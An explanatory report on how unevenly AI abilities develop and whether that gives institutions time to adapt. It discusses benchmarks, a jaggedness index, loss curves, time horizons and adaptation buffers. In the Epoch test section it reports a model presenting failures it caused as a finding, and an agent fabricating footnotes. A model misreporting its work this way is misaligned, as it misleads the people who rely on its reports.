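# Does uneven AI progress help societies adapt, or does it create blind spots?

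## What is jagged AI progress, and why might it matter for adaptation?

An AI system is jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks differs markedly from the human one. Someone who can do research mathematics can usually also draw a readable chart, set up a small experiment and notice when it has gone wrong. AI systems often have some of these abilities without the others, so one impressive or embarrassing result is a poor guide to what else a system can do. That is awkward for governments, employers and schools, which need to know which AI abilities are coming and have time to prepare for them.

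For example, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. A day later, independent mathematicians used several separate checking programs to confirm that all the steps were valid, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

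The same month, the research group Epoch AI published the results of a much more modest test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models, including the two at the top of Epoch's overall index of AI ability, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

The grading explains why the summary is as harsh as "none." In an earlier round of *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each piece of work by the share of items it satisfied on the checklist that a human employee would face. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models,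 it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a graphic too crowded to read easily. But Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

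The study is small (the October round had 11 tasks, all from one organization), so it provides little evidence about how AI would do in other workplaces. It does show that a model can be close to the best in the world at one kind of intellectual work and still need a person to catch its mistakes in another.

### How people measure AI abilities

Much of the public evidence about what AI can do comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a typical example, APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each task has a written request, a set of files and applications (many of them irrelevant, as in a real office) and criteria for grading the answer.

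When scores get close to a benchmark's maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates a good system from a better one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on another test, ARC-AGI-3. Benchmarks also tend to make AI look more capable than it is. Hong and colleagues point out that designers often build benchmarks to compare new systems with old ones instead of with people, choose tasks that are easy to grade, and cannot stop developers from training a system with the test in mind.

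A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Developers typically run these models on servers they control, so they can block some requests and cut off some users. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that the best of them match the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. An ability that only a few companies control in spring may therefore be available for anyone to download by the end of the year.

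### Where the idea comes from

Moravec's paradox, which predates the term "jagged" and is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, holds that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, ran into it while trying to hand over parts of the job to AI. Ho found writing a newsletter article much easier than rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Yet Ho expected AI to manage the website first, with even odds by late 2027, and the article only around the end of 2028. AI also struggled with the dullest task, copying a finished article from one program into another. In February 2026, one AI agent could not reliably copy and paste the text, and another copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

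*Phrase*, a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list (O'Toole, 2026), traces the use of "jagged" to describe AI to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues on a randomized trial of AI help for knowledge workers. The paper proposed that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that it can do some tasks easily but not others that seem about as difficult. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", meaning that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems and still get "very dumb" ones wrong, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that the phrase might have come from there.

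Both versions depend on a comparison with people. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that a frontier is jagged when tasks that look equally hard to us fall on both sides of it. Toner gives the example of several leading models of 2024, which correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

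Examples like that have dated quickly. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds that the unevenness of the newest models no longer lies in simple errors, "which makes it harder to describe". Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to make an enjoyable version of a famously punishing literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model did research that Mollick thinks would have taken people months, and neither Mollick nor other AI systems found a major error in it. But its first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it and identified none of them itself. Such lapses of judgement in competent work are harder to spot than a mistake about whether 9.9 is bigger than 9.11, because the reader has to know the field.

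### Uneven profile and uneven speed

People use "jagged" to describe two different things. One is an uneven profile, where a system is much better at some tasks than at others at a given moment. The other is uneven speed, where some abilities improve quickly while others barely improve.

An overall score can hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 overall on Epoch's index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall score would have misled a company choosing a model to write software. A capability profile, which lists results by field, avoids this mistake for the fields that have been tested.

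AI's weak areas can also improve at very different speeds, as two games illustrate. In the spring of 2026, even the best models had trouble with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Six months later they won more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, as Mantell and Stewart report. Over much the same period, Epoch AI had models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to test whether they would learn from their mistakes. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they did. Early in the year, both games would have counted as weak areas, and an observer could not have told from that alone which weakness was about to disappear.

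This is why the amount of notice people get depends more on speed than on the profile. Warning time is the interval between the first reliable sign of an ability and the date when it can cause harm or disruption. Response time is how long an institution then needs to put a working defence or adjustment in place. Preparation succeeds when warning time is longer than response time. If a regulator needs eighteen months to write a rule and hire people to enforce it, and an ability takes three years to go from first signs to serious harm, the regulator finishes with eighteen months to spare. If the ability takes only six months, the rule comes a year late, even though the profile on the first day could be the same.

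Warning time also depends on measurement, because it starts only when there is a reliable sign. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Both trends shorten warning time, since harder measurement delays the reliable sign and faster growth leaves less time after it.

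Toner therefore urges people to think less about where AI will end up and more about the order in which abilities arrive and the gaps between them. Jagged progress isn't necessarily slow. Toner thinks AI could stay jagged and still be very disruptive in the short run, and sees no conflict between jaggedness and AI eventually outdoing people at most things.

### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which can cover almost any change made because of AI. Adaptation in this sense changes the rest of society, rather than the AI or who has it. The paper borrows the distinction between mitigation and adaptation from climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for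 the warming that happens anyway.

A criminal might use an AI model to write convincing personal messages to a company's staff, hoping that one of them will give away access to confidential files. Training the model to refuse such requests changes the AI, so it falls outside the definition of adaptation. The company can adapt at three later points, through steps that Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. Here, avoidance means making staff names and addresses harder to find, so that fewer messages go out. Defence means training employees, installing tools that flag suspicious mail and restricting who can open sensitive files, so that fewer messages succeed. Remedy means keeping some false documents on the company's servers, so that a successful theft is worth less.

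Their case for adaptation rests largely on the spread of the technology. Training a model to any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to supervise a growing number of developers. Small teams can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model at little cost. In their view, society is unlikely to adjust unaided. Pedestrian deaths, for example, fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people crossed the road more carefully. Such measures take time to design, fund and carry out, so adaptation still depends on warning time.

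### The two rival claims

The hopeful view is that if AI abilities arrive one by one, the institutions each one affects can notice it and adapt before the next appears. AI's weaknesses also slow its effects. *The Shape of AI*, an essay in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve medical evidence reviews in two days, which would normally take about twelve years of work. The system could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but they meant a human expert was still needed. Mollick thinks such bottlenecks probably prevent rapid job losses. While they last, organizations can learn what AI does well with a person still checking its work.

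In the same essay, Mollick warns that a bottleneck can give the impression that AI will never do a job, when a single weakness is holding it back. AI companies look for such weaknesses and work on them. For more than a year, according to One Useful Thing, models could digest a book and plan a good presentation but made dull slides, because they had to build each slide out of computer code. Then Google released a much better image generator, and the whole task became possible at once. Mollick expects little warning of the next such jump. On this view, a visible weakness reassures people right up until it is fixed. Some strengths can also do harm while weaknesses remain, since a system that can break into computers is dangerous even if it cannot lay out a chart.

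Each claim is a comparison with AI that improves evenly at everything. If AI did improve evenly, institutions would have the drawback of needing to attend to every field at once, but one test result would be a fair guide to the others. The comparison also depends on the order in which abilities arrive. Toner observes that with even progress, it might make sense to wait for better systems before building AI defences against cyberattacks or disease. With uneven progress, the defensive abilities could come late, which is a reason to work on them now.

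The hopeful view would gain support if reliable signs came well before harm and institutions used the time to respond, if AI's weak areas held back harm until institutions had responded, or if experiments showed that people who watched AI fail at one task still judged its other abilities correctly. Evidence for the worry would include people underrating AI at unrelated tasks after seeing it fail at an easy one, forecasters and benchmarks missing the jumps that mattered most, or officials citing a weakness as a reason to wait, only for the weakness to vanish. A late response counts against the hopeful view, but only weakly, because an institution that lacked the money or legal power to act would have been just as late if AI had improved evenly.

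## How uneven is AI, and is the unevenness shrinking?

The hope that uneven progress helps societies adapt and the worry that it creates blind spots both assume that AI is uneven enough to matter and will stay that way for some time. If its abilities are becoming more even, institutions will soon lose the chance to adapt to them a few at a time, and the weaknesses that reassure people will disappear too. Checking this requires a way to measure unevenness, and the most explicit proposal for one dates only from January 2026.

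### An index of jaggedness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a 2026 paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, combines a model's results on many tests into one index of how uneven the model is. The tests use different units, so 13 right answers on a mathematics exam can't be compared directly with 41% on a set of visual puzzles. The index therefore measures each result against how people do on the same test.

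To calculate it, take the model's score on a task, x, subtract the human average, μ, and divide by the human standard deviation, σ, which describes how widely people's scores spread around their average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the human average, and a z of −1 puts it the same distance below. Then clip every z at a limit C. If C is 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman result would swamp the others, and a task that no person can do might produce an infinite score. The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

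J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

J runs from 0 to C. A J of 0 means the model is equally far from the human average on every task, whether far above or far below. People are uneven too, but the index defines the human pattern as smooth.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models, a mathematics exam (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
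|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, out of 15 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, so z = 1.99 | 14.25, so z = 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning | 64.2% (22.8 points) | 41%, so z = −1.02 | 75%, so z = 0.47 |
| Average z | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because Gemini 3 Pro improved much more at the puzzles than at the mathematics.

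This example illustrates a method and shouldn't be cited as evidence that AI is becoming less uneven. Morris and colleagues don't endorse these two benchmarks and leave measuring real models to later research. The comparison groups also differ, since only the mathematics baseline comes from experts. And the index was almost bound to fall, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already within two points of a perfect mathematics score. Its successor could gain at most about half a standard deviation there, against more than two and a half in visual reasoning. A model with full marks on both tests would get a J of 0.47. Saturated benchmarks therefore lower the index whether or not the underlying abilities have evened out.

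The choice of tasks matters just as much. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took ten mathematics tests with the same result on each, plus the one puzzle test, its index would be 0.87 instead of 1.50. Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to choose tasks. The first is to use the ten to twenty broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, but this list might miss skills that people lack. The second is to use practical skills, which are easier to interpret, but one European catalogue has about 14,000 of them. The third is to look at what people use AI for, but this would show an ability only after many people were using it.

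Clipping the scores creates a different problem. Suppose a system is 3 standard deviations better than people at breaking into computers and level with them at laying out charts. Its J is 1.5. If its hacking score then rises to 10 and its charting score to 1, the true gap triples from 3 to 9. But the hacking score is clipped at the ceiling of 3, so the measured gap shrinks to 2 and J falls to 1.0. The system would look more even just as its most dangerous ability rose sharply, which is awkward for an index that Morris and colleagues hope might give early warning of safety problems. They admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th. That would make J easier to interpret, but a very good human hacker and a system far better than any human would still get the same score. The full profile of results would be a better guide, provided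 the scores are unclipped.

### Do AI's abilities rise together?

Other evidence makes AI look less jagged. A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on others as well, and researchers have built measures that depend on this pattern, including Epoch AI's overall index of AI ability. According to hugobowne's *Epoch AI*, a set of reference notes, the index uses item response theory, a method that also underlies many human exams. The method gives each model a single ability score and places each benchmark on the same scale. A model is likely to do well on benchmarks below its own level. This lets Epoch compare two models tested on mostly different benchmarks. If abilities varied independently, a model's results on one set of benchmarks would be little help in predicting its results on another.

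Statisticians call a shared influence of this kind a general factor. A common way to look for one is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of test scores that accounts for the most variation among models, called the first principal component. Some of the forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predict this component, then use it to predict how well AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) will do on particular benchmarks.

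On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering were six points apart. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of November 2025, scored 154 overall, and Astra scored 12 points higher within a year, so the gap between Astra's two fields was about half the frontier's gain over that period. The gap is also no wider than the uncertainty range for a single overall score, which for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4. This rough comparison suggests that Astra's abilities in the two fields are not far apart.

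This evidence conflicts with jaggedness less than it seems to. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, whereas jaggedness describes how they compare with people. In the worked example, the newer Gemini model did better than the older one on both tests, as a general factor would predict, but the older one was still far above people at mathematics and below them at puzzles. Comparing models from different years also inflates the correlation. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks tend to rise together, much as height and vocabulary do in children. The correlation is therefore little help in predicting how long after one ability another will arrive.

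### Training loss as a single measure

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed measuring AI by its pretraining loss instead of by benchmarks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when developers train it to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better, and "perplexity" expresses the same quantity in another form. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the techniques developers apply afterwards only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If that is right, a single curve of pretraining loss should track the general level of AI.

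OpenAI published the curve, which covers 13 models and uses text from the company's own code, in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent curve for Claude and explained why loss can mislead.

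Four older OpenAI models are the most informative cases. The figures come from Kaplan's charts, as 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which uses many private benchmarks, so they can't be compared with the Epoch scores above.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
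|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. The reason is that developers measure prediction error, or loss, before the next stage of training, reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model attempts tasks, a grader marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems and write code during this stage, and that the loss does not depend on it. Lorica (2026) also credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's lead in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The same explanation applies to GPT-4.5, which was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower.

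Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Reasoning models arrived in that time, but anyone watching only the loss would have thought that AI had stalled.

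Reinforcement learning may also contribute to the unevenness. It relies on grading a model's answers, so it helps most where answers are easy to grade. Morris and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that reinforcement learning could make models more uneven, while more or different pretraining data could make them more even. If they are right, the steep fall in loss since early 2026 should have made the newest models more even, unless heavier reinforcement learning cancelled the effect.

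Even a perfect measure of a model's general ability would not show how that ability varies across tasks. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes, including that loss is detached from evaluations anyone can act on. A bank's security team cannot tell from a 0.01 drop in loss whether a model can now break into its systems. thezvi quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Loss also depends on the test text and on how a developer divides text into units, so companies can't yet compare their numbers. Loss may still be a better guide than total training compute, which several laws use to decide which models to regulate. Kaplan thinks it is, because better algorithms now get much more ability out of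 the same amount of computing.

### Time horizons in different fields

METR measures AI ability in human working time, which makes it possible to compare fields. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

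METR developed the measure for software and research tasks, then examined whether other fields looked similar. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people needed for the tasks, and calculated the time horizon that best explained the models' published scores. Self-driving needed a separate method.

As of mid-2025, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. On tests where a model operates a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, but they were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress had clearly stalled.

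Whether the unevenness is shrinking depends on the comparison. Suppose AI has a horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of 100 minutes in a strong area and 2 minutes in a weak one, and both double every four months. Two years later, the horizons are 6,400 and 128 minutes. The ratio is still 50 to 1 and the weak area is still about two years behind, but the gap has grown from 98 minutes to 6,272. For someone whose work consists of two-hour tasks, however, the unevenness has vanished, because the system now has better than even odds at both. Institutions should care most about whether AI can do the tasks relevant to them, since harm and disruption usually begin when an ability passes some practical level. When doubling times differ, the ratio changes too. If one field doubles every 3 months and another every 20, as competition mathematics and Tesla's driving did, the ratio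 between them widens about fiftyfold in 20 months.

METR acknowledges that these numbers are noisy. Many benchmarks report only an overall score, so the researchers had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On tests of video understanding, length hardly affected success, so a time horizon was not a meaningful measure. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, a narrow fault that a developer might fix quickly. The sample also over-represents fields where AI does well. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in it.

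No similar cross-field comparison exists for 2026 models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new systems, METR still relies on the 2025 results and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's tasks have also become too short to measure the strong areas well. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Without a reliable measure of how far ahead the strong areas are, nobody can tell whether the weak ones are catching up.

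The same page also shows unevenness within one field. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Among the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest, rather than succeeding about half the time on each. An employer who knew only the horizon could not have known which jobs to give it.

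### Unevenness inside one job

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) finds a similar pattern in how often the company's coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. In October 2026, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A benchmark might group both kinds of task under AI research or software engineering, two of AI's strongest areas.

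Agents' success rates rose on both short and long tasks between March and October. On work that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% to 46%. On work of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Whether the gap between them is shrinking depends on how it is measured. In percentage points it hardly changed, from 10 in March to 11 in October. But agents were 1.8 times as likely to finish a short task as a long one in March, and only 1.3 times as likely in October.

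These are one company's estimates about its own staff and products. Staff also probably delegate more of the work they expect an agent to do well, so the figures may overstate how well agents would do on a random sample of research work. The figures are still a useful complement to benchmarks, because they come from real work at a company with strong reason to get the most out of its agents.

### Will it last?

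Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives four reasons to expect AI to stay uneven. One is that some answers are much easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can mark the result, which is why AI has advanced faster in mathematics and programming. Toner contrasts these with planning children's summer camps, which takes no great intellect but involves reviews, dates and friends' plans, with no obvious way to score the outcome.

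The second reason is context. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants at Georgetown University works with several clumsy web portals, partly outdated guidance, and a mental list of whom to email and whom to call. The third reason is adversaries. Nobody is trying to trick a scientist's AI system, but people do try to trick one that deals with customers on the open web or helps an army. The last reason is physical work. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others. Toner doubts that an AI system without hands-on experience could match the advice of an older colleague who had spent decades in laboratories, even though the colleague could give that advice over a video call.

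The record since then fits the point about checking quite well. AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, something a computer can verify, but Mollick had to step in on whether a literature course was enjoyable, because no computer can verify that. OpenAI's 25% fits less well, because engineers can test whether code that serves models works and how fast it runs. The difficulty there may be context, but the published figures don't show whether it is.

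Toner also sets out, and does not dismiss, a simple counterargument: once AI can do AI research, it can work on whatever it is still bad at, and its weak areas will improve. This idea was speculative for most of AI's history but is less so now. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR estimated that by October the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled, mainly because of AI, although the true figure could be anywhere from a 30% speed-up to a tripling, according to Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (2026). Outsiders can't check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment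 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop. A more capable model does more research, adding to the total research effort that produces the next, more capable model. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that other bottlenecks would cancel the gains from AI labour. But the supply of computing power for experiments could still become a limit later, and the benefits of some new algorithms may only appear in larger training runs.

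The dispute over jaggedness matters for Davidson's loop because the loop treats capability as one number. If research needs every skill at once, the weakest skill limits the pace. METR noted in 2025 that the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills to be automated. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing, so unevenness could delay the process that is supposed to remove it. But METR's estimate suggests that AI can double the pace of research well before it can do all the research itself.

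Automated research would also not affect all of Toner's reasons equally. It could plausibly produce better graders for fuzzy tasks and models that can handle clumsy web portals, because those are problems in the design of AI. It would help less with the rest, because a business strategy would still take years to succeed or fail, attackers would get better AI along with defenders, and a chemist's part would still have to be made in a machine shop. If so, the areas where AI can improve at the speed of a computer would pull further ahead, and automated research might make AI more jagged for some years before making it less so.

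## When does uneven progress give institutions time to prepare?

If AI stays uneven for some years, its abilities will keep arriving at different times. People who find this reassuring give several reasons. An early sign in one field can alert the institutions responsible for that field. When challenges arrive one after another, an institution can give each its full attention. People stay involved in work that AI can only partly do. And a system's defenders may get a powerful new tool before attackers do.

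Each of these can work while the others fail, but all of them require the warning time to be at least as long as the response time.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an agency has to prepare for three uses of AI: fraud, hacking and forgery. It needs 10 months to build a defence against each threat, can build only one defence at a time, and gets 12 months' notice of each.

If all three signs appear on the same day, the agency has 12 months for 30 months of work. When the threats arrive, it has finished one defence and is two months into another. If the signs appear 12 months apart, it finishes each defence two months before the threat arrives, with the same staff and equally serious threats.

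Now suppose that hacking becomes dangerous in the same month as before but gives only 6 months' notice.

| Threat | Sign appears | Agency works on it | Threat becomes dangerous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Month 0 | Months 0 to 10 | Month 12 | 2 months early |
| Hacking | Month 18 | Months 18 to 28 | Month 24 | 4 months late |
| Forgery | Month 24 | Months 28 to 38 | Month 36 | 2 months late |

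The agency misses its deadline for hacking. It then misses its deadline for forgery, despite a year's notice, because it starts the forgery work late. It is idle between months 10 and 18, so an earlier sign of the hacking threat would have let it meet both deadlines.

A year's notice of every threat is still not enough if threats come too often. If a new sign appeared every 8 months, the agency would finish its second defence just in time, its third two months late and its fourth four months late. To keep up in the long run, it needs signs to be at least 10 months apart on average. Uneven progress helps this agency only if it spreads the threats out enough without shortening the notice of each.

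In practice, three threats might go to three different agencies. Their arriving together would then matter less, although the agencies might still compete for the same experts and legislative time. One defence can also work against several threats. A hospital with good offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI. Measures like this build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. Bernardi and colleagues think a society becomes more resilient by getting better at the whole process of adapting. In the example, that would mean shortening the 10 months, and the agency could start on this before it knew what the next threat was.

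### Getting a reliable sign

Morris and colleagues think governments can get advance notice by tracking which of AI's strengths are growing fastest. In their example, an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software flaws could compromise power grids or banks before their defences had matured. A government that had watched the ability grow could have strengthened those systems first.

The faster an ability grows, the less notice this gives. Suppose an ability has to double three times before it becomes dangerous. The government has 24 months to prepare if the ability doubles every eight months, but only 12 if it doubles every four. The UK government thinks the growth of AI's hacking abilities has sped up by about this much, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 brief from the think tank IAPS. A government that had planned around the slower rate would have half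 the time it expected. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance has warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", as Schneier (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*.

Morris and colleagues also concede that when progress is uneven, anyone who tracks only AI's general level could be surprised by a single strong area. Their argument therefore supports measuring more. Uneven progress gives useful warnings if somebody tests the right abilities often enough, but otherwise it makes the warnings easier to miss. They do not check whether such testing would have given warning of any past jump in ability.

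In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed whether such warnings will come. Narayanan expected them to, partly because AI tends to improve continuously and partly because researchers can choose measurements that reveal gradual change. If no early sign appeared, he thought the most likely reason would be that researchers had done too little of the right kind of measurement.

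Cotra asked what should happen if the first proper trial found that AI could already talk high school students through making smallpox. Governments would then have no warning before the danger arrived. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would show AI getting closer, so that governments could tighten controls on the materials instead of halting AI development. But Narayanan accepted that some form of pause could be justified if the evidence were compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. This concession matters because it makes the case for carrying on as normal depend on tests that somebody has to design, fund and run in time.

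In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and a frequent co-author, Sayash Kapoor, describe their plan to turn a leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system. It would show when agents cross the thresholds for large real-world effects in various fields. They stress that it would measure current abilities and make no predictions. Detecting an ability when it arrives is more reliable than forecasting it, but leaves institutions only the time between its arrival and the harm to prepare.

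### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when the most advanced AI systems have an ability that is not yet widely available. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and can prepare.

The argument depends on the difference between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the power grid. At the frontier, the most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can focus on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. The first company to reach a fixed level of ability may have to spend a fortune, but matching it soon becomes much cheaper, which is also why Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train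 OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner thinks something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and the equipment for enriching it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. In Toner's view, the same would happen to permanent restrictions on a fixed level of AI ability, so restrictions provide only a limited amount of time, and their value depends on how people use it.

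Institutions could use this buffer, for example, to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best available AI into widely used security software, or plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological threats, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these measures as a sketch and disclaims expertise in either field. Many of the measures don't involve AI, and most would take years, which is a problem if the buffer lasts only months.

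Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay its end with limited restrictions, such as the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent. The second is to get better at forecasting specific dangerous abilities. If a forecast is clear enough, institutions can start preparing before any model has the ability. Toner thought forecasts were already clear enough for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of doing so.

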